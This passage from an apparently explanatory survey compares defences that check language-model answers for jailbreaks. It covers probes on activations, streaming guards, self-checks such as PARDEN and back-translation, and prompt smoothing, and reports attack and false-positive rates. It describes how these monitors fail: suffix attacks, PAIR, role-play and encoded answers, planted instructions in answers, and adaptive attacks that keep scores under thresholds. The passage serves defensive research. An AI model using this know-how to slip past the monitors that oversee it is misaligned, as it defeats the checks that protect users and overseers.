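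Suppose the probe gives each token in the opening pesticide paragraph a logit of −4 and each token in the nerve agent instructions +4. A token in the opening then has about one three-thousandth of the weight of a token in the instructions, so the penalty for scoring the opening as harmless is tiny, even though the whole exchange is labelled "harmful". But if the probe wrongly gives +4 to a token in a harmless answer, that token takes a large share of the weight and the penalty is severe.

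Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose attacks they had never used for training. They set every classifier's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat. About 1.4% of attacks got past a probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. This probe did better than the cascade's small first-stage classifier and almost as well as its second stage. Averaging and weighting each helped, and the two together worked best, also beating the 2025 training method, which shifted gradually to the highest score so far. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

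These were recorded attacks, so nobody had designed them to fool the probe. The team also cut the exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens. Length may matter, because *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes trained on short texts failed to generalise to long ones. Those probes were built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Training directly on long texts cost more than ten times as much for similar results.

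A probe also works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, and using it requires access to those activations. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe with a fixed policy for one target model. It lists as open questions whether the probe would transfer to other deployed systems and whether a model could learn to evade it.

### Why the probe and the classifier make different mistakes

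The team compared how different classifiers ranked the same jailbreak attempts from least to most suspicious. The probe and the Haiku-based classifier agreed less than the two separate classifiers did with each other, even though all three had learned from similar data. This is probably because the separate classifiers both start from the text, while the probe starts from the target model's processing of it. Anthropic argues in its post on the new system that an attacker can trick a model's final output much more easily than its internal representations. To give a useful answer to a coded question, the target model presumably has to represent what the code stands for. The lower agreement is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

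Averaging two scores helps most when their errors differ. If the errors have the same variance *v* and a correlation *ρ*, the variance of the averaged error is *v*(1 + *ρ*)/2. Averaging therefore halves the variance when the errors are unrelated (*ρ* = 0) and doesn't reduce it when the two classifiers always make the same mistakes (*ρ* = 1). In Anthropic's test, averaging the probe with the Haiku-based classifier let through fewer attacks than either did alone. Averaging the two separate classifiers helped only modestly. The team chose the best weights for each pair on the same data that it used to measure the result, which makes the combinations look slightly better than they are, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and classifier.

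The production system uses the probe twice. It scores every exchange, and if the score exceeds a threshold, the Haiku-based classifier scores the exchange too. The final logit is

*z*(final) = 0.55 · *z*(probe) + 0.45 · *z*(classifier).

An attacker can still get past the defence by keeping the probe's score below the first threshold or, failing that, the combined score below the second.

Anthropic ran this system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic throughout December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Red-teamers sent it about 198,000 queries over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak that worked on all eight questions.

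The table compares the four systems, with computation given relative to the older pair. The 95% intervals are calculated from the counts, assuming that vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate (a Poisson process).

| System | Model protected | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 1,000 queries (95% interval) | Computing cost | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
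| Older pair | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 (0.0100–0.0320) | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 (0.0011–0.0320) | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 (0.0029–0.0205) | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 (0.0001–0.0281) | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The savings in compute are large and easy to verify. Anthropic says the production system uses about 1% as much compute as running Claude Opus 4. The flag rates are less impressive than the company's post suggests. The post reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 study. Compared with the rebuilt older pair, the drop is about a third, and the production system flags slightly more traffic than the two systems before it.

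### Does the ranking hold up?

The counts are too small to establish Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the production system is the most robust of the four. One vulnerability in 198,000 queries is compatible with a true rate between about 0.0001 and 0.028 per thousand, and the intervals for all four systems overlap. Even if the production system were as easy to break as the cascade, red-teamers would find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries about 48% of the time.

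The evidence better supports the more modest claim that judging the answer together with its prompt helps. The three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older pair. If all four were equally easy to break, chance would produce a gap this large in favour of the newer ones between 4 and 5% of the time. This is suggestive, but it assumes the tests were equally hard.

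The comparison isn't quite like for like, because the systems protected different models, which differ in how readily they refuse and how well they follow a request in a complicated disguise. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little when comparing the older pair with the exchange classifier, because the 2025 work found that the classifiers had the most influence on the whole system's robustness. The argument is weaker for the production system, since its probe runs on the protected model's own activations.

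Anthropic also changed the red-teaming rules before the cascade was tested. It replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their grading criteria, for practice. It stopped charging queries against a limited credit, raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that worked on only some questions. Practice questions and a bigger prize should make vulnerabilities easier to find, but free queries could lower the measured rate because participants can waste more of them.

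Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the cascade, but according to a footnote, experts working outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Participants in the same kind of programme also found no universal jailbreak for the production system. This is evidence that the system can withstand motivated outsiders for some time, but much weaker evidence that it can withstand a skilled team with its own software.

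### How much the user has already read

A streaming check can stop an answer partway, but by then the user may have read something harmful. Several groups have measured how early their checks stop an answer.

Classifiers trained on complete answers do poorly on partial ones. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to judge finished answers, and 91.6% of the answers it flagged were harmful. When they applied it after every token, the figure fell to 67.9%. Most answers look odd or ambiguous at some point before they are finished.

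Their alternative, the Streaming Content Monitor, learns from labels on individual words. A language model marked the harmful sentences in a collection of 29,000 answers. The researchers then labelled the nouns, verbs and other content words in those sentences as harmful, leaving out function words such as prepositions. The monitor stops an answer once it has counted *k* harmful tokens. Raising *k* from 1 to 10 increased the share of flagged answers that were harmful from about 84% to 98%, but reduced the share of harmful answers caught from about 99% to 91%.

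On average, the monitor stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens. It caught about half of them within the first 10%. The harmful answers in the collection average about 415 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words, or about four sentences. That is enough for an insult or a single dangerous fact, but someone who wanted a long set of instructions would get little more than the introduction.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a streaming version that labels each token as it arrives. To create its training labels, the developers cut harmful answers off at different points and had several models continue them. They marked a token as the start of the harm if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and another model agreed that the text so far was already unsafe. The guard stops an answer only after flagging two tokens in a row. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the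 streaming version scores only about two points lower than the one that waits for the whole answer.

The Qwen team also had people mark the first harmful sentence in 813 answers. The guard's first alarm fell within that sentence almost 86% of the time. It did worse on 569 answers that included the model's reasoning, which tends to be long and unstructured. It detected harm within the first 128 tokens in about two thirds of those answers.

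These timing figures look better than they should. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, reused the 813 answers and found that the first sentence was the harmful one in 91% of them. They counted a stop as on time if it came before the end of the sentence marked as harmful. Since every answer is harmful, a guard that stopped all of them at the first word would get a perfect score. The larger Qwen3Guard model in strict mode was on time for 89.9% and missed 7.9%. The group's own guard, StreamGuard, was on time for 92.6% and missed 4.9%. On a separate set of harmless answers that resemble harmful ones, though, the two wrongly flagged only 4.6% and 4.5%, respectively.

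StreamGuard tries to predict harm before it appears. For each partial answer in the training data, the researchers generated 16 continuations with four models, scored how harmful each was, and trained the guard to predict the average:

*v*ₜ = (1/16) Σₘ *O*(*x*, *y*₁…ₜ + continuation *m*),

where *O* is the score from a guard that judges complete answers. An answer that begins "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, but most of its likely continuations do. StreamGuard should already give it a high score, whereas a guard that looks for the point where harm begins may let it continue.

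Researchers disagree about whether such early stops are a good sign. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark the first harmful token in 300 answers. Both the Streaming Content Monitor and the streaming Qwen3Guard tended to stop before that point. Fang and colleagues take this as evidence that the guards react to keywords, while Kavumba and colleagues would count the same behaviour as successful prediction. Measuring how often a guard cuts off harmless answers that use the same words would settle the matter. Timing on harmful answers can't settle it, because stopping a harmful answer early does no damage.

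Labels for individual tokens are expensive and may not be necessary. Anthropic's probe learns from labels on whole exchanges. *Kelp* (2025), which also uses the target model's activations, needs labels only for complete answers and beat the streaming version of Qwen3Guard on most datasets in its own tests. In Fang and colleagues' comparison, however, Kelp did slightly worse than that version on average when judging answers.

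Another way to protect the user is to delay the text slightly. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups tokens into sentences or parts of sentences, and displays each group only after a guard has checked it. The guard checks one group while the model writes the next. In the paper's simulation, an average answer had 16 groups of about 10 tokens, and each check took 36 milliseconds. A model writing 160 tokens a second needs 62.5 milliseconds for 10 tokens, so each check finishes before the next group is ready. Only the last check adds a wait, so the total delay is 36 milliseconds, compared with 576 milliseconds if the model paused for every check.

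Averaged over five test sets, their guard flagged 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences, but it also wrongly flagged 7.41% of harmless ones. Anthropic allowed only 0.1% on WildChat, although these test sets contain many more sensitive subjects than ordinary conversation does. Guards built for complete answers did much worse on the group's own test set, which includes reasoning text. WildGuard flagged 45% of the harmless answers at some point, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 59%.

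With this buffer, users never see a sentence before the guard has approved it. But if the guard needs two or three sentences to recognise an answer as harmful, the earlier ones will already be on the screen.

### Decoding hidden content before the check

An exchange classifier has to recognise disguised content by itself. A defender could instead have a model translate that content into plain language and then run an ordinary guard on the translation. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on models that accept images as well as text. All five of their guards checked only the prompt, and they state that checks on answers were outside their study, so their results apply to answers only by analogy.

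The attacks hid requests in 11 ways, such as formal logic, computer code or text inside an image. In the defence, the target model first transcribes any text in the image, then restates the request in one or two plain sentences, and a guard checks the restatement. In a stricter version, the guard also checks the text from before the restatement and blocks the request if either text looks harmful.

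Zhang and colleagues counted a request as broken if any of the 11 attacks worked on it. The table gives their results for the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B with WildGuard as the guard. The harmless requests come from OR-Bench-Hard, a set of requests designed to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals than the table shows.

| Defence | Harmful requests broken | Harmless requests refused |
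|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 25.8% |
| Guard alone | 77% | 48.2% |
| Guard on the decoded request | 68% | 62.3% |
| Guard on the decoded request and the earlier text | 43% | 83.3% |

Decoding by itself helped only a little, and the stricter version refused most harmless requests. Because the test used 100 harmful requests, each success rate is uncertain by about 8 to 10 percentage points.

Decoding helps because a text-only guard cannot read words inside an image. When Zhang and colleagues gave WildGuard a plain transcript of the image, its block rate on image attacks rose from 9% to 92%, the highest rate for any input it received. When they had the model reword the transcript without decoding it, the rate fell to 42%, and decoding recovered only 27 of the 50 points lost.

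Decoding attacks disguised as code can make them harder for guards to catch. The guards blocked 97.4% of harmful requests in plain language and 43.4% of the same requests inside code. When the code was restated as prose, they blocked only 18 to 27%, because the restatement removed details that had made some of the requests look suspicious.

The transcript helps in the same way as the exchange classifier, by giving the check information it lacked. The loss from rewording suggests that anyone who decodes an answer should also check the original text. A decoder would also need the prompt to handle private codes.

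## Giving the answer back to a model as a test

Most of the checks described so far need a trained classifier, and therefore many labelled examples. A model with refusal training has already learned much about what to refuse. A defender can give such a model the finished answer as new input and use the model's reaction as the test. The defender normally leaves out the jailbreak prompt, so the model sees only the text it produced.

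*LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023) asks a model whether the answer is harmful. *PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?* (Zhang, Zhang and Foerster, 2024) asks it to repeat the answer and treats a poor copy as a refusal. Wang and colleagues proposed back-translation, in which one model guesses the prompt from the answer and the target model then responds to the guessed prompt.

Suppose one user asks for a bread recipe and another uses a role-play prompt to get a plan for stealing from a charity. The table shows what should happen to each answer.

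| Method | Bread recipe | Plan to steal from a charity | Extra model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Self Defense | The model replies that the text is not harmful, and the user gets the recipe | The model replies that the text is harmful, and the user gets a refusal | 1, with a very short output |
| PARDEN | The model copies the recipe almost exactly, and the user gets the original | The model declines to repeat the plan, and the user gets a refusal | 1, with about 60 tokens of output |
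| Back-translation | The guess is "Write a bread recipe"; the target model complies, and the user gets the original | The guess is "Plan a theft from a charity"; the target model refuses, and so does the system | 2 |

### Asking whether the answer is harmful

Phute and colleagues put the answer into a fixed question, "Does the following text contain harmful content", and told a judging model to reply with one of two set sentences. The judge can be a new instance of the target model or a different model. They tested GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as both target and judge, with 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each.

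When the question came after the text, each model caught 98% of its own harmful answers. GPT-3.5 blocked no harmless answers, while Llama 2 blocked 9% of its own and 38% of GPT-3.5's. When the question came first instead, Llama 2 blocked 42% of its own harmless answers, including one about opening a spreadsheet.

Phute and colleagues conclude that the method reduces attack success to "virtually 0". But the 98% figure is 49 answers out of 50, so the true catch rate could be as low as 89%. They also hand-picked explicitly harmful answers for Llama 2 and couldn't get optimised suffixes to work, so the test didn't cover those suffixes.

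Later comparisons were less favourable. *AutoDefense* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the method only cut the success rate of a combined jailbreak on GPT-3.5 from 55.7% to 43.6%. Zhang, Zhang and Foerster found that Llama 2 had to block 24.8% of harmless answers to catch 90% of harmful ones.

The model's reply can also be hard to interpret. Phute and colleagues sorted the replies by hand because Llama 2 sometimes ignored the required format. The version in *LightDefense* (2025) automates this by returning a stock refusal whenever the reply contains "Yes, this is harmful". Any other reply lets the answer through, even if the model has avoided the question. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a version that gives the judging model an explicit safety policy and releases only answers it labels safe.

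### Asking for a repetition

Zhang, Zhang and Foerster give an example of a model avoiding the question. They showed Claude 2.1 a list of threats to torture and kill people, and it replied that it didn't have enough context to judge. When they asked it to repeat the list, it refused.

Their explanation is a mismatch with training, which they call domain shift. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but seldom to label texts as harmful. When asked to repeat a text, the model has to produce it, and that is the situation in which it learned to refuse. The model also sees the whole answer before it starts to write, whereas the original answer may have begun with an agreement to help that made the rest more likely.

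PARDEN puts the answer in brackets, adds four short examples, and asks the model to "safely repeat" the text. It then compares the answer *y* with the repetition using BLEU, a measure of similarity developed for judging translations:

BLEU = BP · exp( Σₙ *w*ₙ log *p*ₙ ).

Here *p*ₙ is the share of *n*-word sequences in one text that also occur in the other, the weights *w*ₙ set how much each sequence length counts, and BP is a penalty for a text that is too short. An exact copy scores 1. PARDEN blocks the answer if the score is below a threshold. Otherwise the user gets the original answer, not the copy, so small copying errors don't reach the user. In the Llama 2 test, harmless answers scored 0.95 on average and harmful ones 0.44.

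The researchers collected 552 harmless instructions and tried to get harmful answers to 520 requests. Optimised suffixes produced only 60 jailbreaks of Llama 2, so the researchers also inserted an opening that agreed to the request into the model's answer, which raised the total to 484. With thresholds set to catch 90% of harmful answers, PARDEN blocked 2.0% of harmless ones, while the yes-or-no question blocked 24.8%. PARDEN did better than the question in nine of ten combinations of an attacked model, a safety-trained checking model and a set of harmful texts.

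The test failed when the checking model was Mistral-7B, which had little safety training and would repeat almost anything. In four of five pairings, catching 90% of harmful answers also meant blocking every harmless one.

PARDEN can stop the repetition early, which limits the computation needed for long answers, though the model still has to read the whole answer first. Accuracy was highest when the repetition stopped at 60 tokens, because errors accumulate in longer copies.

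The results fit the domain-shift explanation, but the four examples in the prompt also helped. Accuracy can be measured as the probability that the check rates a random harmful answer as more suspicious than a random harmless one. This was 0.922 for the yes-or-no question and 0.955 for full-length repetition, but 0.941 for repetition without the examples. The examples therefore account for about two fifths of repetition's advantage over the yes-or-no question.

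### Guessing the prompt and asking again

Back-translation goes further and gives the target model an ordinary request to refuse. Starting from an answer *y* = *M*(*x*), it works as follows:

1. If *y* is already a refusal, return a stock refusal.
2. Have a model *B* guess a prompt *x′* = *B*(*y*). If several requests would fit, *B* should choose the most harmful.
3. If *y* would be an improbable answer to *x′*, ignore the guess and return *y*.
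4. Otherwise, give *x′* to the target model. If it refuses, return the stock refusal. If it complies, return *y*.

Step 3 uses the average log-probability of the first *N* tokens of the answer,

*ℓ* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x′*, *y*₁…*y*ᵢ₋₁),

with *N* = 150 and a minimum of −2, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% per token. This protects people with harmless requests from a bad guess. It also creates a weakness, because the system releases any answer that doesn't fit the guess, including a harmful answer that *B* has misunderstood.

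Wang and colleagues used Vicuna-13B, an open model with little safety training, to guess the prompts. In one attack, a story about a criminal mastermind got GPT-3.5 to plan a robbery. The guessed prompt was "Steal from a high-value target", which GPT-3.5 refused.

That attack came from PAIR, a program in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another model complies. Wang and colleagues ran PAIR against the undefended models and then against the whole defended system, so that PAIR could adapt to the defence. The table shows the attack success rates on 50 harmful requests.

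| Target model | No defence | Back-translation, attack tuned on the undefended model | Back-translation, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 64% | 12% | 24% |
| Llama-2-13B | 36% | 2% | 6% |
| Vicuna-13B | 92% | 6% | 44% |

The defence still helps against the adaptive attack, but much less for Vicuna, which has the weakest safety training of the three models. The judging was lenient to the defence, because GPT-4 rated each answer for harm from 1 to 10 and only a 10 counted as a successful attack. Optimised suffixes succeeded at most 2% of the time on each of the three models. Persuasive rewrites succeeded 30% of the time on GPT-3.5 under a stricter judge, down from 92% without the defence.

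Wang and colleagues measured the quality of answers to 80 harmless prompts instead of a false-positive rate. The average rating fell from 8.71 to 8.60 for GPT-3.5, from 7.36 to 7.26 for Llama 2 and from 6.80 to 6.34 for Vicuna. If the whole drop came from refusals that each received the lowest rating of 1, the system refused roughly 1 to 2% of harmless prompts for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 and 8% for Vicuna.

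Some of these refusals may occur because the system detects refusals crudely, by searching for phrases from a list that includes "illegal", "unethical" and "OpenAI". An ordinary answer about tenants' rights that mentions an illegal eviction would count as a refusal at step 1, and the user would get the stock reply.

The two extra calls roughly doubled the time per harmless prompt, from 41.6 to 86.9 seconds on the group's hardware. Stopping the second answer after 20 tokens, which is usually enough to recognise a refusal, cut the time to 49.9 seconds. With this limit, the success rate of optimised suffixes on Vicuna rose only from 2% to 4%.

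### Dividing the judgement among several roles

AutoDefense splits the judgement into smaller tasks. One copy of a model analyses the intention behind the answer, another guesses what prompts might have produced it, and a third gives the verdict. A coordinator passes messages between them. Unlike back-translation, AutoDefense never gives the guessed prompts to the target model.

With Llama-2-13B in all three roles, the success rate of the combined jailbreak on GPT-3.5 fell from 55.7% to 7.95%, and the false-positive rate on ordinary instructions was 6.8%. A single copy that reasoned through all the steps did nearly as well, with a jailbreak success rate of 9.4% and a false-positive rate of 9.2%. It took 2.8 seconds per answer on average, compared with 7.0 seconds for three copies.

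Zeng and colleagues tried nine models in these roles. Going from one copy to three lowered both the false positive rate and the attack success rate for only two of them. For the other seven, one rate fell and the other rose, which is much the same effect as moving a threshold. With GPT-3.5, for example, false positives fell from 4.4% to 1.0%, but attack success rose from 7.4% to 14.0%. A smaller Llama 2 blocked 37% of harmless answers. Adding Llama Guard as a fourth member cut this to 6.8% but raised attack success from 3.1% to 11.1%.

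### Adding a check on the prompt

Sometimes the harm is visible only in the prompt. If someone asks for a fake restaurant review, the answer looks like any other five-star review, and PARDEN's model repeats it. Zhang, Zhang and Foerster found 4 such cases among 520. They doubt that this matters much, since the user could pretend to have eaten there. They also worked out what a second check on the prompt would add, but their formula has an error.

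Let *p* be the share of successful jailbreaks with a harmless-looking answer. Suppose that each check flags a share *a* of the harmful texts and *b* of the harmless-looking texts it reads, and that the two checks make their mistakes *independently*. The answer check alone catches

(1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*.

The second term covers lucky false alarms. If the system blocks whenever either check raises an alarm, a jailbreak gets through only when both miss it, so the combined catch rate is

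(1 − *p*)[1 − (1 − *a*)²] + *p*[1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)],

and the false-positive rate rises from *b* to 1 − (1 − *b*)². The last term of the catch rate is equal to *p*(*a* + *b* − *ab*), or about *pa* when false alarms are rare. The paper prints *p*(1 − *a*) instead, which would mean that a better prompt check catches fewer of the cases that only it can recognise.

With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.02 (PARDEN's results on Llama 2) and *p* = 4/520, the catch rate rises from 89.3% to 98.9%, and the false-positive rate from 2.0% to 4.0%. Only 0.7 points of the gain in catch rate come from cases like the fake review; the other 8.9 come from a second chance to catch ordinary jailbreaks.

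Zhang and colleagues conclude that a prompt check would bring only small gains on their data. That is true if the two checks miss the same jailbreaks, because the catch rate then rises only to 90.0%. If the misses are partly correlated, with correlation *ρ*, both checks miss a share (1 − *a*)² + *ρa*(1 − *a*) of ordinary jailbreaks. A correlation of 0.5 gives an overall catch rate of about 94.5%.

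Even that may be optimistic, because every successful jailbreak has already got past the target model's refusal training, and a prompt check that uses the same model will probably catch far fewer than 90% of them. If it caught 20%, the combined rate would be 91.5%, and the false-positive rate would still double.

These rates also apply to a single attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker facing a 98.9% catch rate would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 65 tries. Real attackers may need fewer because they can learn from failures. Luo and Han tested trained guards that check answers and found that one attack got past a guard on 35% of single attempts, but on 97% of the forbidden goals with repeated attempts.

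### Can an attacker fool the model twice?

One objection to all these methods is that the check relies on the same model the jailbreak has already fooled, or a similar one, so it could be fooled too. Defenders of the methods reply that the check runs in a new conversation, without the role-play or suffix that caused the failure. Zeng and colleagues leave the original prompt out of what AutoDefense checks for this reason.

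That separation seems to matter. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) studied attacks that manipulate a model's preferences in systems that use external tools. The attacks succeeded 75% of the time whether or not GPT-4o-mini was asked to verify its own response. The paper attributes this to the check running in the same contaminated state as the response. These were not ordinary jailbreaks, but the result shows why a defender should not simply add "now check your answer" to the end of a conversation.

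A new conversation doesn't help if the attacker can get instructions into the answer, such as the closing note that might also fool Llama Guard. Back-translation has a similar problem. If the answer opens by thanking the user for asking about cakes, the guessed prompt may be about cakes. The target model will then comply with that prompt, or step 3 will discard it as a poor fit, and in both cases the system releases the answer.

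Zhang and colleagues reply that an attacker has less control over the answer than over the prompt. *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024) tested this directly. The self-check could be attacked, but even then it remained the strongest defence in the comparison, while Llama Guard and commercial filters failed on text with optimised suffixes. The adaptive PAIR results for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are similar. Attack success rose when the program could adapt, but stayed well below the undefended level.

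Encoded answers may be a bigger problem. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guessing model may not be able to read ciphers. Zhang and colleagues noticed that models copy gibberish badly, so PARDEN may block some harmful encoded answers by accident. But it would block harmless encoded text for the same reason, and with a model that copies more accurately, it would let both through.

### Tests on newer models

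Most of these results come from models released in 2023. *Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that models and attacks have changed quickly since AutoDefense appeared, and stresses that such systems need to be retested. In *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) retested PARDEN and a self-judgement check they call Self-Eval.

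They ran nine kinds of jailbreak on Llama-3.1-8B, with 50 harmful requests for each. They measured false positives on both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-4B, using 250 harmless questions from XSTest that were designed to resemble harmful requests.

| Defence | Attack success, Llama | Harmless questions refused, Llama | Harmless questions refused, Qwen | Response time, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 8.0% | 2.4% | 13.6 s |
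| Self-Eval | 17.8% | 5.2% | 4.4% | 14.4 s |
| PARDEN | 5.3% | 17.6% | 50.0% | 123.3 s |

Repetition still caught more jailbreaks than self-judgement, as it had in 2024, but it was much worse for harmless users. It was weakest against fluently rewritten prompts, with PAIR and a related program each still succeeding 16% of the time. It cut the success rate of role-play prompts found by a genetic search from 76% to zero, whereas Self-Eval let 44% of them through.

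When Mia and colleagues tested PARDEN on Qwen with plainly harmful questions, harmful answers rose from 3.7% without a defence to 44.3% with PARDEN. A check that only releases or refuses an answer can't increase harmful answers, so something in the implementation probably went wrong with that model. The ninefold increase in response time on Llama may have a similar cause, because repeating 60 tokens shouldn't take nearly two minutes.

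The same group also tested Self-Eval on an agent, a system in which the model can make plans, use tools and store memories. Self-Eval reduced the share of final answers that were harmful from between 12% and 25% to zero under all three attacks. Under one attack, the average time per task rose from 122 to 503 seconds. Under another, which plants harmful material in the agent's memory, about 96% of the stored memory was still unsafe, because Self-Eval checked only the final answer.

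## Voting over several answers

An optimised nonsense suffix is so finely tuned that changing a few of its letters often stops it from working. Smoothing uses this weakness by voting over the model's answers to altered copies of the prompt. The method comes from image recognition, where researchers add random noise to many copies of a picture and take the most common label.

The defence applies a random alteration *T* to the prompt *N* times, giving the copies *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ ∼ *T*(*x*). The model answers each copy, *y*ᵢ = *M*(*x*ᵢ), and the judge *J* labels the answers. The user gets a random answer from those with the majority label *z*. Someone with a harmless request therefore gets an answer to an altered copy of it, and that answer may be worse than the answer to the original.

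### Changing letters

SmoothLLM, the first well-known version, makes crude changes to a fixed percentage *q* of the prompt's characters. The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt because the defender doesn't know where a suffix begins. SmoothLLM can insert random characters, swap existing characters for random ones, or overwrite one continuous patch.

Robey and colleagues tested it on optimised suffixes that succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. With swaps and more than six copies, both rates fell below 1%. Even two copies cut the original rates to 13.9% and 3.1%, partly because a tie counts as a refusal.

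SmoothLLM did less well against PAIR, the program that keeps rewording a request in fluent English, because a role-play story keeps its meaning when some typos are added. PAIR's success rate fell from 76% to 12% on GPT-3.5, but only from 50% to 25% on GPT-4 and from 82% to 47% on Vicuna.

The suffix search needs gradients, and random character changes don't provide any, so Robey and colleagues couldn't aim it directly at SmoothLLM. They instead attacked a stand-in that applies the smoothing to tokens. The resulting suffixes worked no better on SmoothLLM than ordinary ones, though attacking a stand-in is a weaker test than a direct attack.

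When *q* was large, meaning more noise was added, the models often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words. The judge for suffix attacks searched only for refusal phrases, so it counted these replies as jailbreaks.

### Rewriting the prompt

SemanticSmooth replaces the typos with rewrites that are meant to keep the prompt's meaning. A language model rewrites the prompt in one of seven ways: it corrects the spelling, puts the verbs in the past tense, swaps words for synonyms, translates the prompt into French, summarises it, paraphrases it or formats it in Markdown with headings.

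Ji and colleagues argue that different attacks need different rewrites. Spell-checking helps against nonsense suffixes because it changes much of the suffix, but it does little to a fluent role-play prompt, which has few spelling mistakes. A summary can drop the fictional setting that made the model comply and leave the harmful request exposed. For harmless prompts, the rewrites that change the least are best, since a summary may also drop something the user wanted.

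The researchers therefore trained a small network, the policy *π*, to choose rewrites according to the prompt. It consists of an existing sentence encoder with one extra layer. Training maximises

E[ −J(*M*(*T*(*x*))) ] over jailbreak prompts + E[ C(*M*(*T*(*x*))) ] over harmless prompts,

where the policy picks the rewrite *T*. J is 1 if the model answers and −1 if it refuses, and C is 1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise. The policy thus gains from refusals of jailbreaks and from good answers to everyone else. The reward scores one rewrite at a time instead of a whole vote, which makes training cheaper.

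The table gives results for Vicuna-13B with ten copies per prompt. AutoDAN improves hand-written jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm. All the attacks were tuned on the undefended model. The last column is the share of 541 harmless instructions for which the answer met every stated requirement, such as using only lower-case letters.

| Rewrite | Suffix attack success | PAIR success | AutoDAN success | Instructions followed |
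|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 46.8% |
| Spelling | 14% | 52% | 50% | 42.9% |
| Past tense | 22% | 50% | 48% | 42.0% |
| Synonyms | 10% | 48% | 44% | 37.8% |
| French | 8% | 46% | 48% | 30.1% |
| Markdown | 6% | 34% | 36% | 35.8% |
| Paraphrase | 12% | 40% | 52% | 40.7% |
| Summary | 4% | 28% | 28% | 29.1% |
| Random mix | 8% | 44% | 44% | 30.7% |
| Learned policy | 2% | 20% | 26% | 44.2% |

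Summaries stopped the most attacks of any individual rewrite but were the worst for following instructions. The learned policy did better than each individual rewrite on both measures. It favoured summaries and Markdown for jailbreaks, and spelling and tense changes for harmless prompts. Its training data included suffix attacks, PAIR prompts and instructions from the same collection as the test, but no AutoDAN prompts.

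Spell-checking halves PAIR's success rate in the table, which is odd if it barely changes a PAIR prompt. This is probably because PAIR keeps rewording a request until one version works. Every PAIR prompt in this test had therefore already succeeded once, sometimes by luck, and would sometimes fail on a second try even with no defence. When Ji and colleagues ran PAIR against the defended system, spell-checking cut its success only from 76% to 68%. The table probably overstates how well all the rewrites work.

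The next table compares each of the three models with and without the learned policy. The adaptive rows better indicate how the defence would do against a determined attacker. AlpacaEval uses ordinary instructions and measures how often GPT-4 picks the model's answer over one from an older OpenAI model.

| Test | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffixes, tuned on the undefended model | 100% → 2% | 92% → 0% | not tested |
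| PAIR, tuned on the undefended model | 100% → 20% | 86% → 24% | 92% → 28% |
| AutoDAN, tuned on the undefended model | 100% → 26% | 76% → 0% | 58% → 0% |
| PAIR, adaptive | 76% → 34% | 16% → 2% | 52% → 20% |
| AutoDAN, adaptive | 90% → 42% | 36% → 18% | not tested |
| Instructions followed | 46.8% → 44.2% | 44.7% → 31.1% | 60.8% → 58.7% |
| AlpacaEval, answers preferred | 86.9% → 84.4% | 90.4% → 81.9% | 92.7% → 90.3% |

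The defence still cut the success rate of adaptive attacks by about half or more. Each test used 50 harmful requests, so a single request changes the success rate by two percentage points. GPT-3.5 both judged the votes and scored the attacks. The version that Ji and colleagues published in December 2025 also reports strong results against hand-written jailbreaks and another automated attack, PromptRS.

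The same study suggests that rewriting may not always remove an attack. When Vicuna paraphrased 100 prompts with nonsense suffixes, 83 of the suffixes became readable instructions, many of them familiar jailbreak tricks such as asking for the answer as computer code or in a cheerful tone. People shown one of the model's original answers and two such paraphrases picked the matching paraphrase 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The nonsense apparently carried meaning for the model, and a paraphrase can preserve that meaning.

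### What a vote does to the odds
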